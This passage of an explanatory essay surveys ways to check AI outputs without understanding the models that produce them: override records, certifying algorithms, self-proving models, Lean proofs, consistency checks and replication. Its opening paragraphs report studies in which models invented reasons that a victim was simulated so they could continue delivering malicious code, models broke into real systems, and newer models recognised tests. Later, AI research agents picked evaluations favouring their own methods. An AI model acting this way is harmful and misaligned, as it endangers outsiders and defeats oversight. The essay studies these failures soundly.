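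Järviniemi and colleagues also collected 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. One was that his project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though human programmers commonly have such files. All 15 supported continuing the attack, and Mythos 5 used them more than the other models did. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded the model for reaching whatever conclusion let it finish the task.

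The replay could not test that suspicion, because the cause would lie in the training and AISI did not have the details. It only narrowed down where the fault might be. It is also unclear whether Anthropic has corrected the fault. In 100 other simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and its successor, Mythos 5.1, in 0.3%. But the newer Anthropic models also suspected much more often that someone was testing their conduct, so they may have improved or may just have recognised the test.

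An audit trail also has to be read before it can reveal an error. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concerns four cases in which its models broke into real systems. The company found three of them by having AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a batch that contained the fourth, which came to light only when staff were gathering files for an outside reviewer. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had its model Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This review found no further cases as serious. No group of people could read that many transcripts, so confidence in the result depends partly on the reliability of Claude, which is also an opaque source.

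### Predicting failures from overrides

In *AI Epidemiology* (2025), Kit Tempest-Walters proposes studying an AI model's failures as epidemiologists study disease, instead of trying to explain the model's internal workings. Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill linked smoking to lung cancer decades before anyone knew in detail how smoke damages DNA, and governments acted on the link. Tempest-Walters wants institutions to record automatically what experts do with an AI system's recommendations. Each record would include the request, the system's answer and stated reasons, whether the expert overrode the answer and, if so, what the expert did instead.

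Another AI program would rate how serious the case is, how accurate the answer seems and how well it fits the institution's guidelines. Over time, the ratings would also reflect overrides and how cases turned out. An expert might then see a warning that colleagues had rejected most similar answers. In an invented example, mortgage advisers override 68% of an AI's rejections when the applicant went bankrupt over medical bills but has paid on time ever since. Those borrowers default at a rate of 2.8%, below the average of 3.6%, so the program learns to mark such rejections as unreliable.

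This could show when a source goes wrong, but it cannot show why and is not meant to. Tempest-Walters suggests that researchers could use the patterns to decide where in a model to look, as happened with pellagra. Joseph Goldberger linked the disease to poor diet from 1914, and another scientist identified the missing vitamin in 1937.

The evidence so far is very thin. In a feasibility test, one eye specialist reviewed the program's treatment of three cases and agreed with 17 of its 18 entries. Tempest-Walters reports a good reliability coefficient of 0.89 for the ratings, but this is simply eight agreements out of nine. The one disagreement came in the only case where the specialist overrode the AI, and the program had rated that answer high for both accuracy and fit with guidelines. Under the proposal's rule, the answer would have counted as highly reliable and the specialist would have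 seen no warning. A larger record of overrides might correct this, but nobody has tested that yet.

Overrides would not reveal errors that experts share with the system, because nobody would override them. Tempest-Walters sees the danger that experts' own errors will become the standard, and relies on outcomes to correct them. But outcomes are often missing for one side of the comparison. The mortgage records show how the applicants whom advisers approved later behaved, but include no outcomes for those whom both the AI and the advisers rejected. The advisers may have picked the safest applicants, in which case the low default rate would not mean that the AI was wrong about the rest.

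The method can also find patterns only in recorded information. If a new scanner causes the errors and the records contain only the request, the answer and the reasons, the method will not reveal that the errors cluster around the scanner.

Sorting Horizon's unexplained shortfalls by branch, date and software version could have pointed to several of the bugs years earlier, without anyone examining the code. But the Post Office would have had to record disputed shortfalls as possible Horizon errors, and it usually recorded them as debts.

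## Checking the output instead of trusting the source

Lee Castleton could count the cash in his branch, but he could not check Horizon's figure for how much should have been there. Other outputs are easy to check even when nobody understands the program that produced them. If such a program reports that 8,051 is not prime because it equals 83 × 97, anyone can multiply the two numbers to confirm it, without relying on the program's track record or knowing how it works.

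### Average accuracy and a guarantee for one answer

In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) imagine a student, Bob, who asks a language model an algebra question and gets the answer 42. Bob knows the model scores 90% on algebra tests, but that figure is an average over many questions, and the model could be wrong on his.

A guarantee for one answer means that a wrong answer to any question has at most a small probability of passing a certain check. Bob doesn't have to decide which class of questions his belongs to, because the guarantee covers all of them, including kinds that nobody has tested. The guarantee depends on the check, not the model, so it would still hold if someone replaced the model with a much worse one.

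### Answers that come with a certificate

Computer scientists have long designed programs with such checks in mind. In *Certifying Algorithms* (2010), McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues call an algorithm certifying if it returns a certificate with every answer. A separate program, the checker, takes the question, answer and certificate, and accepts the answer only if the certificate proves it right.

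Suppose a program reports that the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198, the largest whole number that divides both, is 18. Its certificate is the pair of numbers 4 and −5. The checker confirms that 18 divides 252 and 198, and that

4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18

Any number that divides both 252 and 198 also divides 4 × 252 − 5 × 198, which equals 18, so it can't be larger than 18. The user needs to follow that short argument but does not need to know how the program found 4 and −5.

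A "no" often needs a different kind of certificate from a "yes". Suppose someone asks a program to seat guests at two tables so that nobody sits with a person they dislike. A seating plan proves that this is possible, but to prove that it is impossible, the program can return a ring of dislikes with an odd number of people in it: Ann dislikes Ben, Ben dislikes Cara, and Cara dislikes Ann. People around the ring would have to alternate between the tables, which cannot be done with an odd number. A theorem guarantees that such a ring exists whenever no plan does, but the user does not need the theorem to check the ring.

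Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher came to favour certificates after a mistake in LEDA, their library of algorithms. In 1991 LEDA gained a program that tests whether a given network can be drawn without any lines crossing. Two years later, a researcher sent them a network that the program had declared impossible to draw this way, along with a drawing without crossings that proved the program wrong about that network. They took some days to find the bug. The algorithm was correct, but the programmer had made a mistake in coding it. According to McConnell and colleagues, users had accepted the program's "no" partly because they knew that the algorithm was correct. A mathematical proof of an algorithm is about as good a reliability indicator as anyone could want, but it could not reveal a mistake in the code.

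A failed check doesn't locate the bug, or even show that the answer is wrong, because the program may have produced a bad certificate for a correct answer. The user rejects the output, and somebody else still has to trace the error. McConnell and colleagues know of more than 100 certifying algorithms, but for many problems nobody has found a suitable certificate.

### Models that prove their own answers

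Amit and colleagues extend the idea to AI models. A "self-proving" model has to convince a verifier, which is an ordinary program that people have written and analysed. The procedure runs as follows:

1. The model receives a question and gives an answer.
2. The verifier sends the model a query, which it may choose partly at random.
3. The model replies, and the verifier may send more queries that depend on the replies.
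4. After a set number of rounds, the verifier accepts or rejects the answer.

The verifier must have two properties. Completeness means that, for every question, some possible prover could always convince the verifier of the right answer. Soundness means that, for every question and every wrong answer,

probability that the verifier accepts ≤ s

where s is a small number called the soundness error. This holds whatever is on the other side, even a system with unlimited computing power that has read the verifier's code, provided it does not know the random queries in advance.

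The model's accuracy is still known only as an average. If it can prove 96% of its answers on a typical run of questions, at least 96% − s of its answers are right. But a user doesn't have to rely on that average, because she can reject any answer that comes without a proof.

The value s is the maximum probability that the verifier accepts a wrong answer, not the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Suppose s is 1% and a broken model gives only wrong answers. The verifier will accept at most about one in 100 of them, but every answer it accepts will be wrong. Repeating the procedure with fresh random queries makes accepting a wrong answer much less likely. The probability that a wrong answer passes five runs is at most 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion.

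Amit and colleagues tested the idea on greatest common divisors of numbers up to 10,000, using certificates like 4 and −5. The soundness error here is zero, since no certificate works for a wrong answer. A small model trained only to give answers was right 99.8% of the time. Another, trained on certificates and some of the steps for calculating them, was right 98.6% of the time and proved 96.0% of its answers. A user who accepts only proved answers would therefore accept 960 out of 1,000, all of them correct. About 26 of the 40 rejected answers would be right and 14 wrong. Despite its slightly lower accuracy, the model trained to prove its answers is the better choice if mistakes are serious and the user has another way to deal with the 40.

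The experiment demonstrates the method but does little to show that it is needed, because a short algorithm known since antiquity already calculates greatest common divisors and their certificates perfectly. The method also requires a separate model for each kind of question, and somebody has to design a verifier and prove it sound. Nobody knows how to design such a verifier for biopsies, because whether tissue is malignant depends on the patient's body and isn't defined by any calculation on the pixels of a slide.

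### When a person does the checking

People can also act as verifiers, though they make mistakes. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) works out when a person can safely accept a language model's claim by checking parts of it, without knowing how the model produced it.

A random check is useful only if false claims often fail it. Suppose a conference organiser has a schedule that must meet 50 requirements, and it breaks one. If she checks a requirement at random, she has a 1 in 50 chance of finding the fault. She would need about 149 random checks to have a 95% chance of finding it, so she should check all 50 instead.

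Some problems allow much better checks. Multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 tables of numbers, A and B, takes about a billion multiplications by the usual method. To check someone else's answer, C, the verifier picks a random list r of 1,000 zeros and ones and compares A(Br) with Cr. This takes about three million steps, and if C is wrong anywhere, the results differ at least half the time. After 20 rounds, each with a new list, a wrong answer has less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing, and the verifier has done about 6% as much work as the full multiplication.

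Adding rounds can make a human verifier more likely to reject a correct claim. If she carries out each check correctly 98% of the time, and any slip can make her reject the claim, a correct claim is guaranteed only a 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, chance of surviving 20 checks. Zhang and colleagues show how to choose a number of rounds that keeps the risks of rejecting a correct claim and accepting a false one low, but using their method requires knowing how often people slip. Their simulations could not measure this because they used language models in place of people.

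### How Lean checks a proof

Mathematicians can now check much harder claims this way. In November 2026, AI models proved Leslie Valiant's 1979 conjecture that VP ≠ VNP. It concerns two ways of turning a square table of numbers into a single number. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (Naru News, 2026) explains that for larger tables, both add up products of numbers, one from each row and each column, and differ only in the signs. Computers calculate determinants quickly, but Valiant conjectured that no comparably short sequence of additions and multiplications gives the permanent.

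*Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude wrote a 70-page paper and a formal proof of about 73,000 lines. OpenAI published its own proof less than four hours later, with 440,000 lines of formal code.

Both formal proofs are in Lean, a proof assistant. A Lean file contains definitions, a theorem stated in terms of them, and a proof. Lean expands the proof into elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. If a step does not follow, Lean rejects the proof and marks the place. The kernel applies the same rules to every author, whereas Voevodsky's reputation helped protect his error. People could therefore accept VP ≠ VNP before any mathematician had read the argument, and without knowing how Claude came up with it.

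Lean can also catch gaps that human readers miss. The classification of finite simple groups is a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. Its proof fills about 15,000 pages by many authors. Experts announced in the early 1980s that it was complete, but one part had a serious gap, which Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed in 2004 with more than 1,000 further pages. The experts had been right about the theorem even though part of its proof was missing. Lean would not have accepted the proof until someone filled the gap.

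### What a checked proof leaves to trust

A fault in the kernel could let a false proof through. This risk is small, because the kernel is short enough for specialists to examine and independently written kernels can check the same proof. A reader should also have Lean list the axioms the proof uses, because an author could add a false one or leave a gap marked "sorry", which Lean accepts with a warning.

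The definitions are a more likely source of trouble. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, because the natural numbers don't include negatives. Lean will therefore accept a proof that a − b is never below zero for natural numbers, which a reader thinking of ordinary subtraction would call false. A similar mistake in the work on VP ≠ VNP could have been much harder to notice. Mark Jerrum and Marc Snir proved in 1982 that permanents need extremely long calculations if subtraction and negative numbers are not allowed. If the definition of a calculation had accidentally left these out, Lean would have accepted a proof of the 1982 result as a proof that VP ≠ VNP.

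Even with sound definitions, the formal theorem may not be the one people care about. 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026) points out that Lean can check every line of a proof but cannot check whether its formal theorem matches the one in the paper. People have to compare the two. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* gives an example from another famous problem, about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI published a paper with a Lean proof, but the paper's claim was narrower than the one it had announced. Someone who took the claim from the announcement and knew only that Lean had accepted the proof would have believed a broader claim than the paper made.

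This comparison takes far less work than reading the proof. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis in about 17 million lines of Lean. Reading them at one line per second, day and night, would take over six months. But according to *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (Hadari and Koberda, 2026), two organisations that maintain Lean and its library certified the next day that the code proved the standard statement of the hypothesis.

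A second proof can also help guard against a misstated theorem. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) reports that the two proofs of VP ≠ VNP share some ideas but differ in key steps. Having both adds little confidence in the logic, which Lean had already checked. But if the companies wrote their formal statements separately, the conclusion would be in doubt only if both had misstated the theorem.

### Proofs that readers can check for themselves

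The philosopher Kenny Easwaran asked in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability* (2009) why mathematicians refuse to count some extremely reliable arguments as proofs. One common test for prime numbers checks a candidate using smaller numbers picked at random. An odd number that is not prime will fail the test for at least three quarters of the possible picks, so its chance of passing with 50 random picks is below one in 10³⁰. That is far lower than the chance of a mistake in a long published proof.

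Easwaran's explanation is that such an argument is not transferable. A proof is transferable if an expert can become convinced just by considering its steps. But someone who reads a list of 50 test numbers that revealed no problem has to trust that the author picked them at random. A dishonest author could have tried 500 and published only the convenient ones. Readers can rerun the test with their own numbers, but then they are relying on evidence they gathered themselves.

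By this standard, the certificate 4 and −5 is transferable, but many of the longer exchanges between a model and a verifier are not. They convince the person who chose the random queries, but someone who reads the record later cannot tell how that person chose them.

In *Rebutting and Undercutting in Mathematics* (2015), Easwaran traced the requirement to a deeper one, that a published proof should be detailed enough for readers to find the faulty step if somebody finds a counterexample to the theorem. That is, a proof should let people convert a rebutting defeater into an undercutting one. Critics demand almost exactly this of opaque sources, but Easwaran demands it of the argument rather than the mind or machine that produced it. Claude can therefore be opaque while its proof meets the standard. If someone found a fast way to calculate permanents, mathematicians would know that the fault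 lay in the kernel, the axioms or the definitions, and could search those.

A proof of 17 million lines is hard to call transferable, since no expert can consider every step. Readers can run a checker on their own computers, so they have to trust the checker but not Anthropic. Duede and Kevin Davey take up this problem in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024), where they ask whether people can get a priori knowledge from a machine, meaning knowledge that rests on reasoning and not on observation.

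Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in 1976 that four colours are enough for any map, using a computer to check far more cases than they could by hand. Duede and Davey think Appel and Haken gained a priori knowledge, because their program only automated steps of human mathematical reasoning. A language model's bare statement that a theorem is true can't provide such knowledge, since nobody knows whether anything like mathematical reasoning produced it. But people can gain a priori knowledge if they attach a proof checker that automates how humans check proofs, even if the model is entirely opaque and the proof is too long for anyone to read.

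Computers are physical objects and can fail. An early Pentium processor made mistakes in division because a table built into it was incomplete. One could therefore object that trusting a computer's result depends on observing that computers work. But a mathematician who works through a long proof by hand also depends on her brain and memory, and few people conclude that her knowledge of the theorem rests on observation. The objection is stronger against a user who has no idea what Lean does. That user knows only that Lean has a good reputation, so she is in much the same position as an oncologist who trusts the hospital's system because of its record.

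Checking a result can give us knowledge without understanding. Hadari and Koberda say that once the proof of the Riemann hypothesis had its certificate, mathematicians could publicly state their grounds for accepting the theorem, but they still had to explain why the argument works and which of its ideas matter elsewhere. Hila's worry about lost understanding therefore applies even to AI's best-checked results.

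### Consistency checks

Most answers from AI systems can't be proved correct, but people can still check whether they are consistent with each other. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, look for sets of questions whose true answers must be related in a known way. For example, a country cannot win the football World Cup without surviving the group stage, so if a model gives a country a 50% chance of winning and a 40% chance of surviving the group stage, at least one of those figures is wrong.

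Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program far stronger than any human, by rotating the board. If there are no pawns and castling is impossible, rotation makes no difference to who should win, but in one such position it changed Leela's estimate of White's chances from 1% to 71%. Large errors were rare. On a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, the estimate shifted by more than 0.5 in 0.08% of 200,000 random positions. When the researchers deliberately searched for positions with inconsistent estimates, using a stronger setting of the program, they found up to 40 times as many failures as a random search did.

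A beginner can see that Leela's estimates contradict each other, though no human could say what White's chances really were. But the contradiction doesn't show which estimate is wrong, and a system can be wrong consistently. The hospital could rotate its slides and look for verdicts that change. This check would miss inflamed tissue labeled malignant at every angle, and a system that labeled every slide malignant would get a perfect score.

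### Replication and independent measurement

Scientists can also repeat the work that led to a claim. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (Mo, 2026) describes a well-known 2015 project in which only 36% of psychology studies gave a statistically significant result when other researchers repeated them. But a failed replication does not prove the original wrong. Suppose a repeat study has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 2.5% chance of finding the same effect when there is none, and a reader starts out thinking a real effect is 50% likely. A successful repeat raises that probability to 97%, and a failed one lowers it to about 17%.

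Replication also misses any fault that the repeat study copies. Mo describes an investigation of two AI systems that carry out research and write papers. The systems sometimes chose tests that favoured their own methods, or tested a model on data used to train it. Readers could easily overlook these faults in the finished paper, and the investigators needed the logs and code to detect them. Another team that followed the paper's stated method with the same data could get the same flawed result.

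Independent measurement avoids that problem by checking the output against real-world evidence. AlphaFold, an AI system, has produced about 200 million predictions of protein shapes. Mo cites a comparison of one version's predictions with 74 experimentally determined structures of receptors, the proteins through which cells respond to hormones and drugs. The program got the receptors' overall shapes right but often misplaced the smaller molecules that attach to them, which matter most in drug design. Other work found errors in predictions that AlphaFold had rated as high-confidence.

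Laboratories cannot measure all 200 million proteins whose structures AlphaFold has predicted. *Refereed Learning* (2025) uses AlphaFold to show that testing a model against physical experiments can be prohibitively expensive, and argues that people need ways to judge a model's accuracy from a handful of experiments. Until those exist, most predictions will go unmeasured, and trust in them will depend on the model's record on the few that scientists have checked.

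Measurements can be wrong too. Suppose the oncologist puts the chance of cancer at 83% after the pathologist's dissent and orders a second biopsy. If the needle misses a tumour one time in ten and the laboratory never raises a false alarm, a "benign" result lowers the chance to

0.83 × 0.1 / (0.83 × 0.1 + 0.17) ≈ 33%

She now has good reason to think the system was wrong, but not enough to send the patient home.

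### Reasons why an answer is right

When no decisive test is available, people can still ask for reasons. Anantharaman Muralidharan and Julian Savulescu argued in 2026 that users need reasons why an output is correct, which they call justifiability. They argued that this serves users better than transparency, which is information about how the system produced the output.

In their main example, Dave has late-stage cancer. Chemotherapy might give him a few more years, but it would probably cause mouth ulcers and loss of appetite, and he sees little point in living if he cannot enjoy food with his community. His doctor, Susan, overlooks this and favours chemotherapy. An AI system recommends palliative care, partly because of Dave's ethnic group, which happens to correlate with such preferences. A transparent system would show Susan that ethnicity affected the output, which might lead her to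 reject advice that is right for Dave. A justifiable system would give her a reason she could check by asking him, which is that chemotherapy would take away something he cares about more than extra time.

The reasons given for a recommendation need not match the process that produced it. Muralidharan and Savulescu imagine a second AI system that writes arguments for the outputs of an opaque one. If the arguments are good, it does not matter that the first system never used them. Certificates work the same way. The factorization 83 × 97 proves that 8,051 is not prime, however the program found it. Checking reasons also improves on comparing success rates. Muralidharan and Savulescu suppose that one system is right 99% of the time, while another is right 80% of the time and gives reasons. Usually a user should believe the first, but if the second gives a decisive reason why the first is wrong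 in this case, she should believe the second.

They accept that a fluent argument for a wrong answer could mislead users. They reply that people are better at detecting errors in other people's arguments than at producing sound arguments themselves, and that a case for a wrong answer must contain a false statement or a bad inference for someone to find. In the earlier experiments, readers often missed omitted steps, which makes the claim about detecting errors less reassuring.

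The second part is true of proofs but not of most evidence. Suppose the second system writes that crowded, dark nuclei usually indicate cancer, that this slide has them, and that the tissue is therefore probably malignant. Every sentence may be true and the inference reasonable, so that the pathologist finds nothing wrong when she checks the argument, and the tissue may still be benign. If the network responds to a sign of cancer that no human knows about, the second system may also be unable to give a reason that she could confirm.

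Reasons that seem good for single outputs can also hide an unfair pattern across many. In another case from Muralidharan and Savulescu, a bank's system rejects a black applicant because his credit score is below 720, but it usually rejects similar white applicants only if their scores are as low as 660. Either threshold would be reasonable if the bank applied it to everyone. Muralidharan and Savulescu answer that auditors should check for consistency by comparing the stated reasons across many decisions. This could expose the unfairness without anyone looking inside the system. But engineers would need to know what the system responds to in order to remove the unfairness, so transparency is still useful to them.

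The checks vary greatly in cost and in what they leave to trust:

| Kind of claim | Check available | Cost | What it leaves to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| A factorisation or greatest common divisor | Certificate and checker | A few simple calculations | The checker, and the short argument that the certificate is enough |
| The product of two large tables of numbers | Repeated random checks | About 6% of the original work for 20 rounds | That the random choices were really random |
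| A mathematical theorem | Proof assistant | Writing a formal proof, which can run to millions of lines, and reading its statement | The kernel, the axioms, the definitions, and the match with the intended theorem |
| A set of related estimates or verdicts | Consistency checks | Extra runs of the system | That the answers are not consistently wrong |
| A finding from data | Replication | Often as much as the original study | Any data, methods or assumptions that both studies share |
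| The shape of a protein | Laboratory measurement | An experiment for each protein | The instrument, and the predictions that nobody measures |
| A diagnosis from a biopsy | Second biopsy | Another procedure for the patient | That the needle reached the tumour and the laboratory read the sample correctly |
| A recommended treatment | Reasons that the doctor and patient can examine | Their time and the doctor's expertise | That the reasons are true and leave out nothing important |
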